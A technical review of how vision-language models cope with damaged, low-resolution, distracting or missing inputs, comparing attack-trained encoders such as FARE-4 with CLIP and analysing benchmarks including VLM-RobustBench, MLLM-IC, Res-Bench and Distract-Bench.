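Frequency explains only part of the COCO results. All the attack-trained encoders did badly in fog and well under JPEG compression, which mostly alters fine detail. But Yin and colleagues' findings also suggest that attack training should help under noise and blur. Instead, FARE-4's score fell much further than CLIP's under all three kinds of noise, and both FARE-4 and Robust-LLaVA-G did worse than CLIP under defocus, motion and zoom blur.

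### The case for a link between attacks and noise

Other early work gave reasons to expect that a defence against attacks would also help with noise. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, that the two problems are closely connected. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and that a particular image lies at a distance d from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes the image across the boundary with some probability μ, and

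d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that also appears in the certified radius of randomised smoothing. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. On a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the noise itself has a typical L2 size of about 58, or 250 times that distance. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise should therefore also have adversarial examples very close by. To move those further away, a developer has to reduce the errors in noise as well.

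The argument concerns random noise, which pushes an image in no particular direction. Fog pushes every image in much the same direction, so the formula gives no reason to expect an improvement under fog. The argument is roughly consistent with the results for Robust-LLaVA-G, whose caption score fell slightly less than CLIP's under two kinds of noise and by about the same amount under the third, but not with those for FARE-4. It also simplifies, since real boundaries are curved and captions don't divide neatly into right and wrong.

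In 2021 Kireev and colleagues addressed the disagreement in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*. They found that adversarial training could improve a classifier's accuracy on common corruptions if developers chose the budget for that purpose, making it smaller than they would against attacks. The edge calculation suggests one reason. A budget of 1/255 lets an attacker erase edges of up to 2 steps instead of 8, so the encoder can use much fainter detail. If the same holds for multimodal models, the results for FARE-4 may be due more to a budget chosen to resist attacks than to a basic conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

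### Adversarial training or narrow training?

Yin, Ford, Kireev and their colleagues all studied image classifiers. FARE and Sim-CLIP start from CLIP, an encoder already trained on 400 million images and captions, and train it further on a much smaller and less varied collection. Malik and colleagues suspect that this second stage damaged CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar images.

Results on undamaged but unusual images support them. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested several encoders on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. CLIP classified 70.8% correctly, FARE trained with a budget of 2/255 classified 40.6%, and FARE-4, trained with a larger budget, classified only 23.7%. FARE-4 thus lost two thirds of CLIP's accuracy on these difficult photographs, although it was less than five percentage points behind CLIP on ordinary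 ImageNet photographs.

Wang and colleagues proposed training the encoder against attacks from the start, on about a billion images, instead of briefly at the end. Adversarial training can require five to ten times as much computation, so they began with images only 112 pixels wide and increased the width to 224 and then 336. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, classified 46.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, about twice FARE-4's share but well below CLIP's. The remaining gap may come from the training data, since OpenCLIP, a copy of CLIP trained on a different web collection without any defence, scored 46.5%. ΔCLIP beat ordinary CLIP on drawings and on artistic renderings of objects, though its larger network may have contributed. These test sets contain unfamiliar images rather than damaged ones, so the results support the suspicion about narrow training only indirectly.

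The effect of narrow training is clearer in reading text than in captioning, and reading matters more for a receipt. In their 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with several encoders on 500 undamaged images from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. LLaVA answered 42.9% correctly with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE-4 and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP-4. The relative drop from CLIP to FARE-4 was 28% on TextVQA, but only 10% in caption score on COCO. A model can describe a café scene without reading the menu, but it has to make out small details of the lettering to answer a question about a price.

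Users would face this loss of accuracy on every photograph, including undamaged ones. If most of an app's receipts are sharp and evenly lit, an encoder that correctly reads 12 fewer of every 100 such receipts would have to do much better on the damaged ones to be worth using.

Adversarial training alone doesn't explain the loss. The encoder in Robust-LLaVA-H went through two stages of adversarial training, first on web-scale images and captions and then on ImageNet, whose labels name objects. With this encoder, LLaVA answered 21.0% of the TextVQA questions correctly. With AdvXLCLIP-H, which went through only the first stage, it answered 42.3%, almost the same as with CLIP. The ImageNet stage apparently halved LLaVA's ability to read, since an encoder can learn to name objects without preserving lettering. In the 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues also tried an encoder trained on ImageNet without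 any attacks. With that encoder, LLaVA scored a respectable 106.5 on COCO captions but only 11.2% on TextVQA.

AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairest comparison with CLIP because the two have the same number of parameters. With AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA answered 39.0% of the TextVQA questions correctly. Because the test used 500 images, chance could produce much of the four-point gap between AdvXLCLIP-L and CLIP, but not the twelve-point gap between CLIP and FARE-4.

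If narrow training also caused FARE-4's trouble with fog and blur, encoders such as AdvXLCLIP-L should handle ordinary damage about as well as CLIP does. If the budget caused it, they should still fail under contrast loss. The corruption tables in the 2026 paper's appendix can't settle this, because their AdvXLCLIP-L column is probably mislabelled. All 45 figures in it match, to two decimal places, those that the 2025 paper gives for Robust-LLaVA-H, whose encoder is a different network about twice the size. Two separately trained models would not agree so exactly.

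The remaining evidence on large-scale training comes from Robust-LLaVA-G and Robust-LLaVA-H. Both had smaller average falls than FARE-4 on all three datasets, and Robust-LLaVA-G closed more than half of the gap between FARE-4 and CLIP on each. It is uncertain how much of this comes from large-scale adversarial training, because both encoders are also much larger than FARE-4 and the language model was trained with each of them in place. FARE-4 was put into a LLaVA whose language model had been trained with ordinary CLIP.

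### Noise as a defence

Some defences leave the model unchanged and alter its input. Malik and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every image before passing it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the attack-trained encoders, while scores on clean images hardly changed. The gain remained when the attacker optimised over many noisy copies to prepare for the noise, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

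To find out why adding noise works, they also compared the model's vectors for an attacked image and the clean original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.53 without added noise and 0.71 with strong noise. An attacker chooses thousands of tiny pixel changes so that their effects on the encoder add up. Random noise disrupts this, so the encoder processes the attacked image more like an ordinary noisy photograph, which CLIP handles fairly well. With an attack-trained encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise barely changed it.

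Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In the 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues put various phrases before the request for a caption. Under attack, Robust-LLaVA-G scored 76.8 with the plain request, 81.9 with a warning that someone had tampered with the image, and 87.7 with an irrelevant sentence about clouds over an ancient city. The irrelevant sentence helped more than the warning, so the gain probably came from using a prompt that the attacker had not prepared for. The same changes barely helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, whose score stayed below 6.

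Neither method gives any reason to expect an improvement on ordinary damage. Adding noise doesn't remove fog or uncover a total hidden by a thumb, because neither kind of damage depends on a precise arrangement of pixel values. The noise may also hide faint print that the model could otherwise have read. In the COCO test, CLIP's caption score was a third lower under the most severe Gaussian noise than under the mildest.

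Another approach is to train the model on noisy images. Robust-VLGuard, a safety dataset from 2025, came with a training method that adds Gaussian noise to the images. Its developers had found that even random noise could make vision-language models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the training reduced this effect. They combined it with DiffPure-VLM, which uses an image-generating model to turn an attacker's perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise that the retrained model can handle. This work addresses damage that no attacker has optimised, but it covers only noise over the whole image. It also mainly measures whether the model stays safe, which doesn't show whether the model can still read details such as a price correctly.

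### From the whole image to part of it

Most of the 15 corruptions affect the entire image, so these results are only indirect evidence about partial damage. Snow and frost come closest to it, because flakes and ice crystals hide some areas and leave others partly visible. Snow and frost lowered the caption score by 14% and 18% for CLIP, 50% and 58% for FARE-4, and 25% and 31% for Robust-LLaVA-G. These results give no sign that attack training helps a model cope with hidden areas. But the snow corruption also whitens the whole picture, so part of the drop under snow may come from lost contrast.

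The training objectives don't suggest much benefit either. Both FARE and large-scale adversarial training expose an encoder to faint changes, spread over the image, that leave everything visible. The encoder never has to work out what a covered area contains, or whether the rest of the image is enough to answer from. Attack training might still help in a more limited way if an encoder that reacts less to small disturbances produces more accurate vectors for the patches around a thumb covering part of the image. Caption scores for fully corrupted images can't show whether this happens.

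None of these encoders protects against errors in the question's text. LEAF, a method from 2025, trains CLIP's text encoder to withstand small changes to individual characters. These changes resemble typing errors, except that an attacker chooses them. LEAF suits systems that use that encoder, such as image search and some image generators. LLaVA uses only CLIP's vision encoder, so LEAF would not help it with a misspelt question.

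## Benchmarks of damaged images, from whole-image blur to covered regions

None of the 15 corruptions in Malik and colleagues' tests completely covers a single region of the image, and the LLaVA model they used dates from 2023. Other benchmarks test a wider range of models without special defences, and some of these benchmarks hide part of the image. Their results show how much hiding a region lowers performance compared with damaging the whole image.

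### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with public weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine models that answer straight away. The other two are versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Saxena and colleagues took a fifth of the questions from two multiple-choice sets, 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and damaged the images in 49 ways. MMBench mostly tests whether a model can perceive and interpret a picture, while MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions in subjects from science to the humanities, each with ten options. Of the 49 types of damage, 42 have three levels of severity and seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. Each question is scored against the same answer in every setting.

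The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models lost on MMBench under some kinds of damage to the whole image, averaged over three models in each family.

| Damage | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
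| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, whereas severe darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered them by only 1.6. Enlargement by a factor of six did the most harm to every model, lowering scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Severe elastic distortion lowered them by up to 28.8 points.

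It is odd that enlargement does so much harm, since it removes nothing from the image. The loss may come from a later step, such as the way a model shrinks or divides an oversized image, but accuracy figures aren't enough to identify which step is responsible. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the general pattern arises because the vision encoder divides the image into patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels relative to one another, so a patch no longer resembles those in the encoder's training data, whereas darkening and compression leave everything in its place. They did not test this hypothesis.

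Attack-trained encoders showed nearly the reverse pattern, doing worst under contrast loss and fog. Robust-LLaVA-G's caption score fell less than ordinary CLIP's under glass blur and elastic distortion, so large-scale attack training might help with the kinds of damage that harm undefended models most. This is a guess until someone tests it on newer models.

Flipping the image vertically lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues call both changes trivial, but some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered image. Flipping an image can change which object is on top, and inverting its colours can change the colour of a car, but responses are still scored against the original answer.

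### How much of the image's benefit remains

A drop of ten points means little without knowing how much the image was contributing. Some questions are answerable from the text alone, and no damage to the image can make a model lose those. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model without any image, and defined

visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

relative corruption error = (accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with the damaged image) / visual gain

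A relative corruption error of 0% means the damage did not change accuracy, and 100% means the model was no more accurate than it was with no image.

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and 42.0% without them, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Its worst drop was 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 35.2% with the images and 23.8% without them, a gain of only 11.4 points. Its worst drop there was smaller, at 9.0 points, but was a larger share of the gain, at 79%. Across the nine models, the average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

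The relative corruption error is closely related to Kang and colleagues' measure of whether a damaged input does more harm than a missing one, which is positive exactly when the error exceeds 100%. Saxena and colleagues found that a damaged image was still better than none in nearly every setting. They report only two exceptions, severe enlargement and severe elastic distortion for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, which they call "truly adversarial". But in both cases the drop was 7.4 points and the visual gain was 7.1. That difference is a single question if the total was 324 questions, which fits the published MMMU-Pro percentages better than 532.

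The ratio becomes erratic when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B's average relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, because its accuracy rose slightly in about three quarters of the settings. The model probably relied so little on the images that these changes were mostly chance, rather than a benefit of the damage.

Net drops in accuracy also understate how many new errors image damage causes. Under mild glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B went from right to wrong on 10.6% of the MMBench questions, but its accuracy fell by only 8.3 points because it went from wrong to right on some others. Those gains don't help a user whose receipt the model now misreads.

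### Severity and difficulty

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how badly damaged an image looks only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model. This is convincing for comparisons between kinds of damage. A person would find a photo at a tenth of its brightness much harder to read than one with mild glass blur, but the models did worse on the blurred one. An app that asked users to retake dark photos but accepted slightly rippled ones would be rejecting the photos that the models handle better.

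The comparison depends on how severe the benchmark's designers made each level. They ordered the levels within each kind of damage, but "low" glass blur is not necessarily as severe as "low" darkening. A milder setting for glass blur would have reduced performance less.

Within a single kind of damage, severity predicts the loss of accuracy better than their conclusion suggests. They found that a stronger level of damage reduced accuracy less than a weaker one in 30.2% of the combinations of model and damage on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect and the three drops came in random order, the figure would be about 83%, since only one of the six possible orders increases steadily. The number of drops above ten points on MMBench also rose with severity, from 2 at low to 9 at mid and 38 at high, out of 378 at each level. The weaker relationship on MMMU-Pro may be due in large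 part to chance, because most drops there amount to only a few questions.

Glass blur is the clearest exception, since its mildest level did the most harm. This may be because glass blur both swaps pixels and smooths the image, and the published settings increase only the smoothing. Stronger smoothing would partly hide the swapped pixels, making the "severe" version less disruptive.

### Masks, overlays and borders

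Six of the 49 kinds of damage affect only part of the image. A centre mask covers the middle of the image, random masks cover 5% to 25% of it, and a grid mask hides a regular pattern of small regions. The other three add a line of text, a watermark or a border. Saxena and colleagues publish the accuracy drop for one of these six only when it ranks among the five most harmful kinds of damage for a model at a given level. The table gives the largest published drop for each kind, in points and as a share of that model's visual gain.

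| Damage | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Centre mask | 9.0, or 21% (Molmo2-4B, high) | 5.6, or 52% (Gemma-3-12B, high) |
| Grid mask | 2.8, or 6% (InternVL3.5-8B, low) | 7.4, or 44% (Qwen3-VL-30B, high) |
| Random mask | 1.2, or 2% (Qwen3-VL-4B, low) | 4.9, or 35% (InternVL3.5-8B, mid) |
| Text overlay | 2.3, or 5% (Gemma-3-12B, low) | in no list |
| Watermark | 1.1, or 2% (Qwen3-VL-30B, low) | 4.0, or 35% (Qwen3-VL-8B, mid) |
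| Border | in no list | 0.9, or 8% (Molmo2-4B, low) |

These drops are much smaller than the worst ones for whole-image damage. Severe enlargement lowered Molmo2-4B's MMBench score by 33.1 points, nearly four times as much as the severe centre mask did. Anything missing from a list did no more harm than the fifth item on it, so no mask, overlay, watermark or border lowered any model's MMBench score by more than 12.7 points.

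On MMMU-Pro, the same kinds of damage removed a larger share of what the image contributed. The severe centre mask removed about half of Gemma's visual gain, but severe enlargement still did more harm, removing 92%.

Covered regions can be a serious problem even when average accuracy barely falls, because the average mixes masks that hide nothing relevant with masks that hide the answer. Suppose a mask hides the decisive detail in a tenth of the images, and the model gets all of those questions wrong but answers the rest as well as before. Accuracy falls by ten points. It could fall by just as much if the mask made every question slightly harder but left every answer recoverable. A better model could regain all ten points in the second case, but in the first it could only guess or abstain. The thumb on the receipt covers about 2% of the image, less than half of what the mildest random mask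 covers, but the average drop of about one point is irrelevant to a user who wants the total it hides.

The benchmark also can't reward a model for noticing that the answer is missing, because the prompt tells the model to respond with only the letter of an option. A model that rightly says it can't tell scores the same as one that guesses wrong.

The choice of questions also affects how large the differences between models look. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, argue that most questions in current datasets do little to separate models, so averaging over all of them hides real differences in robustness. MMD-Bench, from *CLEAR* (2026), applies 16 kinds of damage at three levels to six existing sets of questions. One of the six contains only questions that its makers had verified as unanswerable without the image, which excludes questions that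 damage to the image can't affect.

### MLLM-IC: a wider range of models

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, a benchmark that combines 40 kinds of image damage with 34 narrowly defined abilities. Qiu and colleagues classify damage as global, pixel-level or regional. Global damage, such as blur, applies the same change to the whole image. Pixel-level damage, such as noise, changes each pixel independently. Regional damage affects some areas differently from others. It includes occlusion, which sets all pixels in certain areas to zero. They also count weather as regional because rain and snow partly cover the scene.

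They published a breakdown for 11 models on about 8% of the benchmark, a subset with 50 questions per ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Damage | Average of 11 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Weather | 61.9 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Occlusion | 61.5 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Local changes of shape | 59.3 | 60.7 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
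| Noise | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| Compression | 56.2 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Blur | 55.1 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Occlusion lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, compared with 9.9 for blur. VLM-RobustBench also found that covering part of an image does less harm on average than the worst whole-image damage, and here the result holds for closed models too. GPT-4o lost the most under occlusion, 7.5 points, although several much smaller models lost only two or three. Only MiniGPT-4, the weakest model, lost nothing, but its accuracy was just 27.7% on clean images and so had little room to fall.

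The results for compression differ sharply between the two benchmarks. In VLM-RobustBench, severe JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point, but in MLLM-IC compression lowered scores by 8.8 points, almost as much as blur. Newer models may handle compression better. The scales also differ, since Qiu and colleagues set the top level for many kinds of damage at the point where a person can only just recognise the image. A ranking of damage types therefore partly reflects how severe each benchmark made each type, and occlusion might have lowered scores by far more than 3.5 points if its scale had run up to the same point.

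Qiu and colleagues also checked whether artificial blur resembles real blur. They artificially blurred 4,913 sharp photographs and compared them with real blurred photographs of the same scenes, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. The distance between artificial and real blur was 15.9, compared with 22.9 between the sharp photographs and the real blur. They call the artificial blur a faithful approximation, which seems generous because the remaining distance is more than two thirds of the distance between sharp and blurred photographs. They also compared images rather than models' answers, and tested only motion blur.

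### Loss of resolution

Shrinking an image affects all of it, but small details disappear first. In a shrunken photo of a receipt, the restaurant's name may still be legible when the prices are not. Low resolution can therefore act like partial damage, affecting mainly the regions with small details.

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,200 questions, with each image shown at 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. It excludes questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. Averaged over all questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.3% at the smallest size to 56.7% at the largest, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 36.2% to 59.9%.

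The averages combine tasks that respond very differently to resolution. For questions about a scene's general content, a straight line fitted to the results of eight models rises from about 72% to 74% over the range of sizes. For reading text, the line rises from about 30% to 76%, though it only approximates the results. Accuracy on text is very poor at small sizes, improves quickly once the characters are clear enough, and then levels off. Someone who tested a model on scenes alone would conclude that low resolution hardly matters.

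Li and colleagues describe a widespread lack of robustness, but their measure of instability adds up every change in accuracy between neighbouring image sizes, including improvements. MiniCPM-o-2.6 improved or held steady at every step, from 36.3% to 58.5%, and its instability score of 0.222 is the size of that improvement. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst score, but about four fifths of it is improvement from the smallest size to the largest. The measure therefore mostly reflects a desirable result, that models do better with more detail.

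Their attempts at repair had modest effects. A program that sharpens and enlarges small images raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3% when it doubled the size of images 224 pixels wide. Real images at the doubled size gave 53.2%, so the program recovered about a third of the loss. Adding a blank margin, which makes the input longer without adding information, raised accuracy by about two points at most, and very wide margins lowered it slightly. Training a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model on spatial questions at mixed resolutions left its accuracy in reading text unchanged at 54.0%.

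All the source images were at least 1,344 pixels wide and high, and the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The study shrinks only clean images, so it doesn't show how low resolution combines with glare or a covered region.

### Damage in the encoder and damage in the answer

These benchmarks score only the final answer. When it is wrong, the vision encoder may have failed to capture something, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder captured. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated these cases with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors from one stage of a model, in this case to name the object in the picture. If the probe succeeds, those vectors contain the information in an accessible form.

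One study applied noise, blur and snow to images of common objects. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for a probe on the encoder's output but by only 2.8 for the model's written answers. InstructBLIP, an older model, showed the same pattern, with drops of 2.7 and 0.5. For LLaVA-NEXT, the two drops were nearly equal, at 7.6 and 6.8. The language model may thus look more robust than the encoder that feeds it.

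Chandhok and colleagues think this robustness is largely an illusion. On clean images, the probe on InstructBLIP's encoder named 98.0% of the objects correctly, but only 70.0% of the model's own answers were right. Much of the visual information was not reaching the answer even when the image was intact, so losing some of it made little difference. If they are right, a small drop in a benchmark score can mean that a model uses the image poorly, and a model that used it better might show a larger drop while still giving more correct answers.

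The results reversed in a second experiment, on photographs of everyday scenes, where they replaced only the object with a silhouette and left the background intact. For LLaVA-NEXT, the probe on the encoder lost 13.8 points, while the written answers lost 26.4. For InstructBLIP, the losses were 8.2 and 18.3. The outline and surroundings often still indicated what the object was, and a simple classifier could often still identify it from the encoder's vectors, but the language model frequently failed to.

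This matters for partial damage because it suggests that many of the errors are avoidable. The useful information had survived the encoder. But a probe trained for one task has an advantage over a general model. It only has to choose among a fixed set of objects, and it can learn from its training images that boats usually appear on water, so part of its success may be informed guessing. Recognising a boat by its surroundings is also much easier than recovering a price from the rest of a bill.

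Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, also argue that weak use of the image and over-reliance on language priors do not explain every failure on damaged images, because different kinds of damage disturb perception in fundamentally different ways. The contrast between noise and silhouettes fits that view.

Chandhok and colleagues also found that an undamaged background can make a model's answers worse. When they removed the background and left the object intact, LLaVA-NEXT's answers improved by about five points. Only blurring the background improved them by 6.7 points. Partial damage can therefore help if it hides a distraction.

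### Irrelevant additions and models that reason

There is little evidence so far that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, cope better with damaged images than other models do. The intermediate steps could help by letting the model look for other evidence and check whether its reading of the image makes sense.

In VLM-RobustBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images and the direct version scored 35.2%. Severe enlargement removed almost all of this advantage, lowering the reasoning version by 23.1 points to 26.9% and the direct version to 26.3%. Over all 133 settings, the reasoning version lost 3.8 points on average and the direct version about half a point. The reasoning version still scored much higher in most settings because it started so far ahead.

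In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, leaves everything in the image legible and adds something true but irrelevant, such as a list of suggested tips printed next to the total on a receipt. They collected 800 questions, mainly about mathematics, charts and diagrams, and had people design 100 example distractions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then wrote editing instructions modelled on these examples, and an image generator carried them out. Human experts checked every result and kept 506 images in which the distraction left the correct answer unchanged.

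For fairness, the comparison pairs each reasoning model with the direct model it was built on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell 6.3 points on the edited images, from 80.0% to 73.7%. Five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. On the edited images, four of the five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, were less accurate than their direct counterparts.

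Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of visual corruption to the images in eight sets of questions and found that reasoning models and their direct counterparts behaved much alike. Among questions that both had answered correctly on clean images, both stayed right or both went wrong 91.1% of the time. When they applied such corruption to the 506 original images from Distract-Bench, the direct models again had no advantage. The reasoning models' additional weakness thus seems specific to distractions.

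Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to models using distractions as evidence in their reasoning. Wrong answers mentioned the added material much more often than correct ones; for OpenAI's GPT-5, the rates were 53.4% and 9.1%. Some of the figures fit this explanation less well. Wrong answers that mentioned the distraction made up 11.3% of all GPT-5's answers, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so it would probably have got many of those questions wrong anyway. Among the reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, MMR1 mentioned distractions most often but lost the least accuracy, so a model can evidently mention irrelevant material without being misled by it. The edits clearly caused errors, but how they did so is less certain.

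The distractions are also artificial, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they may not represent the variety of real ones. The benchmark covers only cases where the evidence for the correct answer remains fully visible. A photograph of a bill with the total covered and a misleading number nearby would test whether a model uses the wrong number when the right one is missing, which is probably more dangerous for someone paying the bill.

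GPT-5 is the newest closed model in any of these benchmarks, and none of them includes the frontier models of autumn 2026. Newer models may well do better, since Qwen3-VL outperformed Qwen2.5-VL on Distract-Bench. But every open model that Saxena and colleagues tested, including the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, lost at least 26 points on MMBench under severe enlargement, so high accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness to every kind of damage.

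## Experiments with damaged text, missing inputs and inputs that disagree

The benchmarks of damaged images leave the question intact and almost always include an image. In practice, a user may also mistype the question, the image may fail to upload, or an app may attach a caption from a different image. The meaning of a mistyped question can usually be recovered, but the content of a missing image cannot, and a wrong caption shows no sign of damage. A model may handle one of these conditions and fail at another, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

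### Damaged text

Text can be damaged at three levels. Character-level damage changes single characters, as when someone mistypes a word or a text-recognition program reads a 0 as an O. Word-level damage drops, adds or replaces words. Sentence-level damage rewrites the whole sentence, for instance by translating it into another language and back. "What is the total on the bill?" might become "Whta is teh total on the bill?" at the character level, "What is the sum on the bill?" at the word level, or "How much does the bill come to?" at the sentence level, though a person would hardly count the last two as damage.

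Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, tested models under 87 settings of text damage and 96 of image damage. One of their main models, CLIP-BART, combined a CLIP encoder with BART, a language model that is very small by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They compared 11 ways of adapting the model to a task, including a single adapter, which is a small set of extra layers trained while most of the model stays fixed.

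With clean inputs, CLIP-BART with a single adapter answered 65.4% of the questions in VQAv2 correctly. At the highest severity, it kept on average 85.8% of that score under image damage and 77.6% under text damage, or accuracies of about 56% and 51%. On GQA, another set of questions about images, it kept 82.5% and 67.5% of its clean score. The effect of text damage also varied far more by type, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on VQAv2, compared with 5 for image damage. Character-level damage did the most harm.

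Chen and colleagues conclude that these models are more sensitive to damaged text than to damaged images. The scores support this, but the comparison is uneven. When they replaced the picture with a blank white one, the models still kept more than half of their score on all three sets of questions. Image damage could therefore lower the score by at most half, and the 14% drop on VQAv2 was more than a quarter of what the picture contributed. Text damage has no such limit, because an unreadable question gives the model nothing to answer.

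They also damaged both inputs at once, combining text damage (misread characters, swapped synonyms or back-translation) with image damage (noise, zoom blur, JPEG compression or snow). Accuracy could fall further than with either kind of damage alone, and the types that reduced it most on their own also did so in combination. These results don't establish whether the two losses add up or reinforce each other.

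They also found that training on more task data tended to lower the share of its score that a model kept when inputs were damaged. As with the caption scores of the attack-trained models, a lower share doesn't necessarily mean a lower score on those inputs.

Current language models were trained on far more misspelt text than BART was, and can probably understand text despite most typing errors. Misread numbers are harder to correct, as in the receipt test with AI glasses. When a system recognises text in an image and passes it to a language model, damage to the image also damages the text. This affects the evidence for the answer as well as the wording of the question.

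### Missing inputs

How much accuracy a model loses without an input depends first on what that input contained. *DataVista* (2026) tested five multimodal language models on multiple-choice questions about videos that present data in charts. The models received the questions alone, with subtitles, with video frames, or with both. On questions that only required reading off data, average accuracy was 39.4% with the question alone, 46.7% with subtitles, 71.4% with frames and 74.3% with both. Removing the frames therefore lowered accuracy by 27.6 points, while removing the subtitles lowered it by 2.9. On questions about change over time, removing the subtitles had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 6.5 points. The models relied mostly on the frames, which was reasonable because the frames contained the charts.

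It is more worrying when a model can't use an input that contains the answer. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, found this problem with sound. They tested how well models could name the event in a video clip, using two multimodal language models, VideoLLaMA 2.1 and VITA 1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, and CAV-MAE, a classifier with 160 million parameters and no language model. Kinetics50 contains 50 human actions that are mostly easier to see than to hear, while VGGSound contains 309 kinds of event whose sound is relatively more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning on each dataset.

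| Model | Kinetics50: both inputs | no sound | no video | VGGSound: both inputs | no sound | no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 82.3 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 65.5 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA | 78.9 | 76.6 | 17.1 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 44.1 |
| VITA | 83.6 | 84.3 | 9.9 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 13.0 |

CAV-MAE is a useful control. It named 46.0% of the actions in Kinetics50 from the sound alone, so the sound contained enough information to identify at least that share. VideoLLaMA and VITA, which are more than 40 times larger, extracted much less information from it.

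VITA even improved when the sound was absent, by 11 points on VGGSound. This may be because it can mistake recorded speech for a request from the user, as it apparently did with a clip of a man at a desk who talks while opening and closing a drawer. VITA asked how it could help instead of naming the event. Adding noise from traffic, crowds or weather also raised its accuracy on VGGSound, from 32.0% to 41.4% on average, perhaps because the noise drowned out the speech.

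By Kang and colleagues' measure, damaged sound harmed the two language models slightly more than missing sound in seven of eight comparisons and equally in the eighth. Damaged video greatly reduced accuracy, but less than removing the video did. On Kinetics50, 15 kinds of video damage lowered VideoLLaMA's accuracy to 44.4% on average, compared with 17.1% without video. CAV-MAE kept 59.9%, since it could still use the sound.

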